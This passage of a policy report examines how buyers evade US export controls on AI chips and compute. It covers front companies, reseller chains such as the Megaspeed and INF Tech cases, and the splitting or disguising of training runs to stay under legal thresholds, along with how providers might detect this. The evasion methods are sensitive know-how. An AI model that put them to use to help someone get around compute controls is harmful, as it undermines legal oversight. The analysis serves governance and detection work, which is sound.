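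This narrowing hurts investigators more than compute providers, because providers never had access to the database. The law reserved it for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, for banks and similar institutions. Investigators can no longer look up the reported owner of a newly formed Delaware company after something has gone wrong.

A separate 2016 rule still requires banks to ask corporate customers about their ownership. FinCEN proposed changes to it on 17 November 2026, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) summarises. The proposal would make permanent an existing exemption that spares banks from collecting the owners' details again each time the same company opens another account. It also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting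 a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

None of this places a duty on compute providers. A customer's bank account gives a provider some reassurance, because a bank has at some point asked who owns the company. But the provider doesn't see the answer, and in a case like Marlin's the company would have named Ms Tan.

Under the standard that the Bureau of Industry and Security used for years, a listing on the Entity List covers the named company and its branches but not a legally separate subsidiary. A listed company can therefore set up a new company abroad and buy through it. The bureau used to respond by listing the new companies one at a time.

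The Affiliates Rule introduced the 50% test at the end of September 2025, automatically extending the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies. The rule combined owners' stakes, so two listed companies with 25% each were enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security also described large minority stakes and shared board members as warning signs that required further checks. An exporter that could not work out the percentage had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping.

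The rule imposed strict liability, so an exporter could be liable even for an honest mistake. This is harsher than the "knowledge" standard in the remote access rule. Thea Kendler, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Axios that the rule's success would depend on whether small and medium companies could handle the extra work and on how well the government could enforce it.

The rule applied for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the old standard therefore applies, and a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not restricted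 unless the bureau has listed it too.

The pause probably makes little difference for AI chips going to Chinese companies, because the ultimate-parent test applies whether or not anyone in the chain is on the Entity List. It matters more for listed companies outside the restricted countries, such as Megaspeed in Singapore.

### Megaspeed

The cloud company Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. Megaspeed then quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

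The old name alone should have prompted questions about ownership. A former Chinese parent doesn't prove that a company is still under Chinese control, but when a gaming offshoot suddenly buys $2 billion of AI chips, a provider or chip supplier should want to see its full ownership chart and where the money came from.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later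 took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The central allegation is that Megaspeed helped get restricted chips to China, which the company denies. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) recounts a December 2025 statement in which Megaspeed said that several inspections over six months by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". But in November 2026 Megaspeed told reporters that it was examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

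Singapore's findings are narrower, but they bear more directly on ownership checks. Its government said Megaspeed's former chief executive had also been chairwoman and one of the company's "key controllers". Police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people were continuing in November 2026. The company replied that she had left in August 2025 and that its business was lawful.

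The clearest official finding in the Megaspeed case is that somebody gave an incomplete account of who controlled the company. Neither a test based on ownership percentages nor an inspection of the machines would have exposed this. An inspection can establish that the chips are still in their racks, but not who directs the company that owns them. This may be why Megaspeed can point to clean inspections while the investigations continue.

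On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List: six Megaspeed companies and affiliates, and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users, Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* reports. The law requires only reasonable cause for such a judgement, which is not a finding of guilt.

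The listing came about two years after the investigation began and well after the purchases. Because the Affiliates Rule is paused, the bureau had to name each affiliate, and the listing wouldn't automatically cover a new company if Megaspeed set one up in December 2026.

### Two Californian companies

Hidden ownership is not always the problem, because records sometimes show who owns a customer. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) reports on two Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, researched their ownership at CBS's request, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026). C4ADS used corporate filings and other ownership records.

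The first company is RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose. ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), a summary of the CBS investigation, identifies its parent as Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, which is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. RiCloud had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and later became a "preferred" cloud partner with priority access to advanced chips. CBS asked Nvidia what background checks it had made beforehand, and Nvidia did not respond. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

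CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college. That could justify more questions, but it is weak evidence about who controls the company.

These reports contain no sign that RiCloud concealed its parent, Yuxing. An ordinary ownership check should have found Yuxing at the first step, and perhaps Nvidia did find it. Selling chips to a company in California for use in California isn't an export, so the parent's location would not by itself have required a licence. If RiCloud wanted to use the same chips in a data center abroad, the ultimate-parent test would apply.

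RiCloud's own customer is harder to explain. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips (2,400 GPUs, at the usual eight per server) to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer, for $120 million. The lease was worth nearly 200 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000. ChinaTechNews reports that Agencia committed between $488 million and $598 million to AI data center deals after appointing Yuxing's chairman as its own.

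Agencia did not respond to CBS's request for comment. When it announced its move into data centers in February, it described the move as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. Small companies do change business, and many have moved into AI. A shareholding chart can miss that a company's chairman is connected to both parties to a lease. Anyone checking Agencia as a customer should have asked where the money came from and who would be using the servers. The reports don't identify the users.

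The second company, Aivres, makes servers containing Nvidia chips and is an "elite" Nvidia partner, the highest tier. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the US put Inspur group companies on the Entity List in March 2023. It kept the same offices and staff, according to Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). Aivres itself is not on the list, so searching the list for its new name would find nothing, but checking its corporate history would quickly lead to Inspur.

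Asia Times, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. Prokerala reports that the equipment went on to China. Other accounts of the same investigation describe servers in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance used remotely, which export rules did not clearly forbid at the time.

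Whether an ownership test links Aivres to Inspur depends on the size of Inspur's stake. Deutscher calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes a parent company in which Inspur holds only a third. If that is right, and the parent owns all of Aivres, Inspur's stake would meet a 25% ownership threshold but not a 50% one. The shared history, offices and staff would then be better evidence of control than the stake.

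The Affiliates Rule wouldn't have covered Aivres even if it had been in force, because it extends the Entity List only to foreign companies and Aivres is American. Whether Aivres needs a licence to ship servers abroad depends largely on who receives them and who will use them.

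## Resellers between the provider and the user

A provider can learn from an ownership check who its customer is, but not who will use the machines. Many customers are resellers, and some sell to other resellers. Most resellers exist for ordinary reasons. They bill in the local currency, answer questions in the local language and get bulk prices that a small customer couldn't get alone.

Resale weakens screening because each seller checks only its own buyer. Suppose a data center in Japan buys 1,000 H100s and leases them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents them to an IT company in Kuala Lumpur, which rents them to an AI lab in Shanghai. Even if the data center checked the reseller perfectly, it might never learn that the lab was using the chips.

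| Party | What it can see | What it has signed | What it gains or loses by asking further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | The data center's name and address, and perhaps its main tenant | A sale to the data center | Protection from export penalties, at the risk of losing a large sale |
| Data center | The Singapore company's papers and payments, the load on the machines, and the addresses that people log in from | A lease to the Singapore company | Protection for its future chip supply, but the tenant may go elsewhere |
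| Singapore reseller | The Kuala Lumpur company's papers and payments | The lease, and a rental to the Kuala Lumpur company | Perhaps a better defence if things go wrong, at the risk of losing its margin |
| Kuala Lumpur reseller | The lab's name, staff and bank account | A rental from Singapore, and another to the lab | Very little, since it already knows the user |

The reseller that deals directly with the lab knows the most about it but is the furthest from the chips. The data center has the most to lose if American officials investigate, but it has only indirect evidence of who is using the chips, such as engineers who log in from Shanghai without hiding their location. Cloud providers also have the technical means to look at what their machines are running, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud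 Compute*).

### Chinese universities and Amazon's resellers

The best-documented resale cases come from Chinese state bodies, which post their purchases on public databases. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, an August 2024 Reuters report by Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, covers more than 50 of these tender documents. It identifies at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services over the previous year. Four of the 11 named AWS as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries rather than directly to AWS.

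In the clearest case, Shenzhen University bought an AWS account through a company called Yunda Technology. According to a March 2024 tender document, the university spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on the account for an unspecified project. The account gave it access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. Yunda plainly knew that the university was the customer, but the reporting doesn't show whether AWS knew.

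The sum was small, enough for Shenzhen University to rent one server with eight A100s for about four months at the price another Shenzhen university paid. That university, SUSTech, paid a local reseller 196,000 yuan for four months on one such server, or about $1.17 per GPU per hour, according to a case-by-case list Reuters published with the story.

The other three AWS cases provide less evidence about chips. Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan but told Reuters it did not complete the purchase. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an account that supposedly gave access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS replied that most of the money was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. The price supports AWS's explanation, because at SUSTech's rate 85,000 yuan would rent 4,000 A100s for about two and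 a half hours.

The last of the four, a state-backed center for chip-design software, said it spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3 model. The purchase conflicted with Anthropic's ban on use from within China, which was a contract term and not a law.

The largest request by far, which did not mention AWS, came in March 2024, when an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) sought 500 servers with eight A100s each. A company in Hefei fulfilled the tender in April, and Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used. The US government added USTC to the Entity List in May, so a search of the list in April would not have found it. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, so the 4,000 requested total about 20 million, well above the threshold that the remote access rule later set.

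But those servers may have been in China. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until the US restricted the chips in 2022, and a rental inside China would not be evidence of how foreign providers screen their customers. Tan describes the 11 entities as seeking cloud services in third countries, but the Reuters reports don't show where most of the servers were.

Reuters noted in 2024 that renting restricted chips through the cloud did not violate US export rules. The Shenzhen University rental might well be lawful today too. Eight A100s are about 0.3% of the remote access rule's threshold, so an identical rental would matter under the rule only if the data center already had many other customers from restricted countries and the bureau counts them together.

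AWS also sought Chinese customers itself and was not simply fooled by local middlemen. Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon had dedicated sales teams for Chinese clients at home and abroad. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its China regions, and it removed several promotional posts.

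*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the Shenzhen purchase came to light only because journalists searched procurement documents. Private companies don't publish their tenders, so Reuters found buyers who were making no effort to hide. The figure of 11 is therefore close to useless as an estimate of how many Chinese organisations were renting through resellers.

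### INF Tech

The Wall Street Journal described a much larger arrangement in November 2025, in which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The chain below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which retells the investigation.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker with links to Inspur. Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. The racks hold 2,304 chips, 72 in each. Indosat installed them in Jakarta by October 2025 and rented the computing power to INF Tech. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

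According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found INF Tech as a client, and Indosat bought the servers only after INF Tech had signed. Representatives of Fudan University reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract.

So at least two sellers in this chain knew who the user would be. Nvidia said that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, but that leaves open whether Nvidia knew about the tenant. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation and that Indosat supports any customer that satisfies it. INF Tech said that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

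The deal required no deception. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Entity List, and lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with the rules of the time. Tom's Hardware places the servers in Jakarta. PC Gamer writes that they went to China, which would have been a much more serious matter, but this appears to be a misreading.

The lawyers' view is probably right for November 2025, but it is less certain than it looked. It was already debatable whether chips bought with one Chinese tenant in mind needed a licence, and Indosat's purchase was tied very closely to one. The government would have to argue that Indosat bought the servers for INF Tech, and Indosat would reply that it owned the servers and sold a service.

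Since 19 November 2026, the same deal would have needed a licence on two separate grounds. Indonesia is one of the five countries with their own licence requirement, and the cluster is over the size limit. If each chip performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 40,000, and the 2,304 chips have a combined TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit. If Indosat still serves INF Tech on this scale, Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

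Tan thinks that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That seems too dismissive of their value for training. At 40% of full speed, the chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month and reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly a year and a half, which is slow for a leading company but quite useful for a start-up.

Some chains have only one company between Nvidia and the user. The Decoder reports that Aolani Cloud, a top-tier Nvidia cloud partner, has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Nvidia defended the arrangement publicly, telling the Journal that the export rules allow such clouds outside China "by design". A reseller therefore doesn't always hide the user. Often the law allowed it to rent out chips that the user can't legally buy.

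### Funnull

A reseller can itself be the problem, as a case from outside AI shows. Funnull, a company in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment sites. Victims in the United States reported losing more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*. The Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, on 29 May 2025.

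The scammers wanted IP addresses at Amazon or Microsoft because other companies can't easily block an address that may also serve thousands of honest websites. The security company Silent Push named the practice "infrastructure laundering". Hackread's *FUNNULL Unmasked* reports that Funnull rented more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft, and kept acquiring new ones as the providers took the old ones down.

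Amazon told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the accounts behind these addresses used fraudulent methods and never paid, and that it lost money as a result. If so, Amazon didn't know it was dealing with a reseller. Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering* also concludes that Funnull probably used fraudulent or stolen accounts, and says providers blamed blind spots in their systems for not catching this in real time.

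Zach Edwards of Silent Push found it odd that Amazon could catch the activity more than 1,200 times without connecting the addresses to one company. Amazon apparently treated each account as a separate case of abuse. By May 2025, Edwards no longer saw Microsoft addresses in Funnull's network but still saw Amazon ones, KrebsOnSecurity reported when the sanctions were announced. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts that year.

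Unlike the Chinese rentals, the business Funnull served was illegal throughout, because fraud is a crime whoever supplies the servers. Reselling addresses was not an offence in itself. No sanctions barred American companies from dealing with Funnull until 29 May 2025, when US law began to generally prohibit it.

Funnull is good evidence that taking down accounts one at a time doesn't remove a determined reseller. It is weaker evidence about GPUs, because internet addresses are cheap and easy to replace. A scam site that loses one can move to another within hours, but a lab in the middle of a training run can't replace 1,000 connected GPUs that quickly.

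### Whether resellers know their customers better

Resellers could plausibly improve screening. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur can visit a local customer's office, read its registration papers in the original language and ask around. It will probably recognise a sham business sooner than a compliance team in Seattle. The January 2026 licence conditions for certain chip exports to China already rely on the recipient for this kind of screening.

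The cases support half of the argument, that middlemen know their users. Yunda knew that it was supplying Shenzhen University. Indosat knew that its tenant was INF Tech, and Aivres had introduced them. In each case the middleman knew the user well and went ahead anyway, because no law required it to refuse and it made money from the deal. Funnull presumably knew its customers too.

Local knowledge therefore helps only if the reseller has a reason to act on it or report it to its supplier. Indosat has a reason today, since it could lose access to Nvidia's chips. A small reseller in China has less reason, because it risks only an AWS account that it may be able to replace, and it might lose its best customers if it reported them to an American company. The argument for relying on local knowledge seems strongest for established resellers in unrestricted countries whose business depends on continued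 supply. A provider can also make its resellers promise to check their buyers, but it then has to find out whether they do.

A reseller can itself have a hidden owner, in which case its local knowledge works for the other side.

### When a seller who did not ask is liable

A seller that asks a reseller about its customers might get an answer that forces it to refuse the business. Deliberately not asking does not protect the seller, because the government can treat this wilful blindness as "knowledge". In American criminal law, wilful blindness generally means believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The export regulations also let the government infer knowledge from a conscious disregard of known facts.

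The Bureau of Industry and Security's general guidance has long allowed an exporter to rely on what its customer says unless there is a "red flag", a fact that suggests something is wrong. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to look into it and can't tell its staff to stop collecting information.

Suppose the Japanese data center is ordering more H100s for the Singapore reseller, and that together the GPUs will exceed the 12 million TPP threshold.

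If the reseller presents convincing but forged contracts with Singaporean banks, and nothing else looks odd, the data center probably lacks knowledge. If the reseller instead won't name its users, asks for support in Chinese and sends engineers from Shanghai to test the machines, a data center that signs anyway would have great difficulty claiming that it didn't know. If a manager also deletes the question about end users from the customer form, the government has evidence that the data center deliberately avoided finding out.

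The hardest case is a data center that saw no warning signs and never asked who the final users were. Under the older approach, it probably would not have been liable. The remote access rule requires due diligence, which makes ignorance a much weaker defence. The rule also covers indirect supply, so selling through a reseller doesn't exempt a deal. It isn't clear how many layers of resellers a data center must check, but a cautious one will at least ask each reseller who the final users are.

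Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) warns that officials also see a red flag when a company on the Entity List controls a customer, even with a stake below 50%. That red flag could lead them to attribute knowledge to the seller.

Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* notes that the Entity List's requirements, unlike most rules about end users, apply regardless of what the exporter knew. This matters most when the chips themselves go to a listed company. It is less clear that it helps when the company only uses them remotely, because the old position on cloud services still applies outside the new rule.

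Financial sanctions are stricter, because they cover services as well as goods. The Treasury can impose civil penalties under strict liability, even if the violator did not know it was breaking sanctions. An American provider that rents servers to a sanctioned company through two honest-looking resellers could in principle have to pay a penalty, though the Treasury has discretion and considers the provider's compliance efforts.

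The last reseller can least plausibly claim ignorance, because it signed a contract with the user. It may also be the hardest to punish. The remote access rule requires a licence for exporting, re-exporting or transferring chips, and a reseller that only holds a contract for computing time does none of those things. American officials could accuse it of helping others break the rule, or put it on the Entity List. But if it has no chips of its own and no assets in the United States, its owners can close it and start another company.

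## Splitting a training run across accounts and providers

A developer can hide its identity behind a false name, a front company or a reseller. It can also hide how much computing it is doing by splitting or altering a training job to stay under the size at which a rule applies. Policy researchers call this compute structuring.

The term comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $27,000 in cash may split it into three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report. Banks look for this by adding up a customer's deposits, and US law makes such splitting a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Compute providers could add up a customer's jobs in the same way, but no US law currently requires them to.

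There seems to be no public case of a developer caught splitting a training run to get under a legal threshold. The evidence comes from proposals, laboratory tests and cost models, so it tells us more about whether splitting could work than about how often anyone tries it.

### Three forms of structuring

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) distinguish between running jobs one after another, running them side by side, and disguising them as other work.

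A developer can split a training run into consecutive jobs by training for a while, saving the partly trained model's weights, and loading them into a new job under another account or at another provider. Seferis and Fist regard this as the most straightforward form of splitting because it barely changes the training itself, only the logistics. It leaves a trace because every job after the first has to begin with the upload of a very large file.

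Running jobs side by side is technically harder. Large training runs already use many copies of a model, which train at the same time on different data and combine their updates, normally after every step. This requires exchanging so much data that the chips need special high-speed links, so big runs have mostly stayed at one site. In low-communication training, the copies train separately for many steps before combining their updates. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but on small models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, with four servers of eight GPUs each.

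The method has since been used for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes start-ups that trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, though the start-ups were mainly trying to show that such training was possible. By 2026, a 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, had been trained this way.

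Large AI companies also train across several sites for reasons unrelated to evasion. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples and expect the practice to spread, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. So a provider can't treat training traffic between data centers as suspicious in itself.

Disguise means making a training job look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a finished model answering users' questions. A developer can combine it with either kind of splitting.

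### What the thresholds amount to

The remote access rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 758 H100s, each performing about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If they run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises two laws that set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

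The table shows how long the 758 H100s would take to reach both these thresholds and the training totals Rahman gives for two well-known models.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | About 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
| California threshold | 10^26 | About 10½ years |

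These times assume 16-bit numbers. Training in 8-bit could nearly halve them without using up any more of the TPP limit.

A Chinese company can thus stay under the US limit at a single site and still train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024. Training a model that reaches California's threshold at that site would take too long to be useful.

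The legal effect of splitting a job depends on the kind of threshold. The European and Californian laws count all the computation that goes into a model and place the duty on its developer. A developer that trains a model in ten pieces has the same duties as one that trains it in a single run, so splitting can only help it avoid detection. The remote access rule concerns how much computing power a data center supplies, so spreading the work over several sites may bring a customer under the limit. Running jobs one after another has no effect on that limit, because TPP doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. Disguising the work also has little effect, unless the customer falsely claims the exemption for recommender systems.

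The European and American rules also create different motives for splitting a run. A developer that hid a large run from European regulators would still want to sell the model in Europe, and would have to explain where it came from. A Chinese company that stays under 12,000,000 TPP at each site gets the chips without waiting for a licence that the US government may refuse. Since 19 November 2026, the American limit has probably been the strongest reason to split a run.

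### What "linked data centers" does to the sum

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of three sites in Japan. Each site supplies about 11 million TPP, just under the limit. If the three are "linked data centers", the rule counts them together, for a total of about 33 million TPP. That is nearly three times the limit, and new chips for them need a licence. If they are not linked, the company has 2,100 H100s without any site exceeding the limit. In 90 days these could perform about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if splitting the training run across sites did not slow it down.

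Morrison Foerster notes that the buildings can be linked digitally, so they don't have to be close together. The wording clearly covers a cloud company that runs three sites as one system.

The definition is much less clear about three unrelated hosts connected only by one customer's training job, which sends updates between them. A strict regulator could argue that the job makes the sites share work and replicate data. The hosts could reply that they share nothing and that their tenant made the connection. The hosts' reading seems more natural, because the definition describes how facilities operate, not what a tenant does with them. Even on the strict reading, the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and a host that supplies 700 GPUs may not know that the other 1,400 exist.

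Intent could also matter. The export regulations prohibit actions taken to evade them, so a company that chose three small hosts purely to escape the limit might be in a worse position than one that chose them for their price. The Bureau of Industry and Security is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could settle these questions when it revises the text.

Dispersal also wastes computing power, because copies of a model that rarely exchange updates diverge. Rahman's cost model suggests that dispersed training is feasible, but costs about three times as much as training in one place at 10^25 FLOP and becomes much more expensive towards 10^26. A government or a large company could afford to pay triple, but it would compare that with the cost of a front company, which might let it keep all its chips in one building.

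### How a detector would add the pieces up

Seferis and Fist propose that providers sort jobs one by one and then add up the suspicious ones.

To classify a job, the provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer says it is training, the provider records it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines with fixed limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training. A job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training", and a job that exceeds none counts as something else.

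The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, or the provider would overlook the pieces of a split run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24, so that the provider still notices a piece one hundredth the size of the whole run.

They argue that disguise can't defeat this kind of sorting. A developer can add fake activity to a training job, but it can't remove the computation that training requires. It could slow the job down, but that would delay the model.

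The provider then looks at a customer's jobs that may be training and adds up the computation used by those that ran one after another. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combines both kinds. An inspector examines the customer if the total passes the legal threshold or if the combined speed passes a separate limit.

The speed limit is the main safeguard. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that nobody who stays under it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a period of three years, the limit would be about 1.06 × 10^17 operations a second, or roughly 270 H100s at 40% of full speed.

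A developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into four equal, consecutive jobs, each taking 90 days on about 975 H100s. No job would reach 10^25 FLOP, and the running total wouldn't pass it until the tenth month. But the cluster would run at more than three times the speed limit from the first day, so the developer would gain nothing by splitting the run.

But the same limit also flags every honest customer with more than about 270 H100s, which cost roughly $400,000 to $800,000 a month to rent at $2 to $4 per GPU per hour. The bandwidth limit has a similar problem, because Seferis and Fist would set it at the speed of modern GPU connections, which most large AI clusters have. They accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run, and they expect the number of inspections to be manageable because few companies can afford frontier training. This expectation is more plausible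 for a threshold of 10^26, where the speed limit would be about 2,700 H100s, than for one of 10^25.

The test for data exchange relies on the heavy traffic produced by training copies of a model side by side. A model with 100 billion parameters fills about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If two copies exchange full updates after each of 100,000 steps, each sends about 20,000 terabytes. Reducing that 500-fold still leaves 40 terabytes, which a provider can easily notice. The exchanges also tend to come at regular intervals.

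Seferis and Fist name training that needs almost no communication as one case in which their method fails. For example, a developer might train parts of a model independently and join them at the end. They cite research in which this worked, but at a scale far below the frontier. The problem gets worse if the separate parts can also be small.

### How the assumptions hold up in December 2026

The method depends on five assumptions about providers and developers, and most of the evidence for them dates from 2024 or earlier.

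Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training. This may still be true of the very largest runs, though nobody seems to have published a count for 2026. But a developer that splits a run needs only providers that can host a piece of it, and there are far more of those. The neocloud review by Nanos and colleagues covered 25 providers, and even a telecommunications company, Indosat, could host INF Tech's cluster. Seferis and Fist write that the exact number isn't significant. That is true of the arithmetic, but in practice a developer can place pieces of a run with any provider outside the scheme, and nobody will count them.

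The assumption that providers can record the necessary measurements is the best supported, because they already record most of them for commercial reasons. Only some providers also record how heavily each GPU is used. This may be difficult for a provider that rents out bare machines, because the customer controls the operating system that reports GPU use.

The method also depends on providers knowing who their customers are, so it has the same weaknesses as KYC checks. A provider adds up each customer's jobs separately, so a developer using three front companies looks like three customers, each with a total that starts from zero. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could protect privacy by sharing identifiers instead of legal names, but two providers can match their identifiers only if both have identified the same real customer.

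Pooled reporting is the assumption furthest from being met. A provider that hosts a third of a run can't see the other two thirds, so providers have to report large jobs to one another or to a central body. No such body exists in the United States. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but it lapsed in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished its 2024 proposal to make providers report large training runs by foreigners. The remote access rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, which is much easier than compiling a record of jobs across companies. So far the main obstacle has been political, as Seferis and Fist expected.

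The last assumption is that a developer has a deadline. Seferis and Fist put it at about 18 months, although a typical run takes about 100 days, and they call a scheme "effectively safe" if it forces an evader to take at least three years. This is convincing for a company that wants to sell a competitive model, since a model three years behind the frontier would find few buyers in 2026. It is less convincing for someone who wants one particular capability, such as help with cyberattacks, and doesn't mind being behind, because they can wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute that capability requires.

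### Telling training from other work

Even if providers pooled their reports perfectly, they would still need a way to check customers' claims that they aren't training models. The fixed limits in the sorting stage flag a lot of honest work, so providers need a finer test to tell which flagged jobs are training runs.

The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. The customers in those data were not trying to hide anything, and in April 2026 the review still listed deliberate evasion as untested.

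Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested it two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. About once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings show how hard a chip is working but nothing about the customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the job. The experiments covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data center chip. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model) and 185 were other work such as rendering and physics simulation. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

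In each of five rounds, they then devised new disguises to exploit the detector's weaknesses and retrained the detector on the results. In the last round, they could also study the detector's inner workings when devising the disguises. To test the detector on unfamiliar kinds of disguise, they repeatedly left one of the 20 families out of its training data and measured how well it detected that family.

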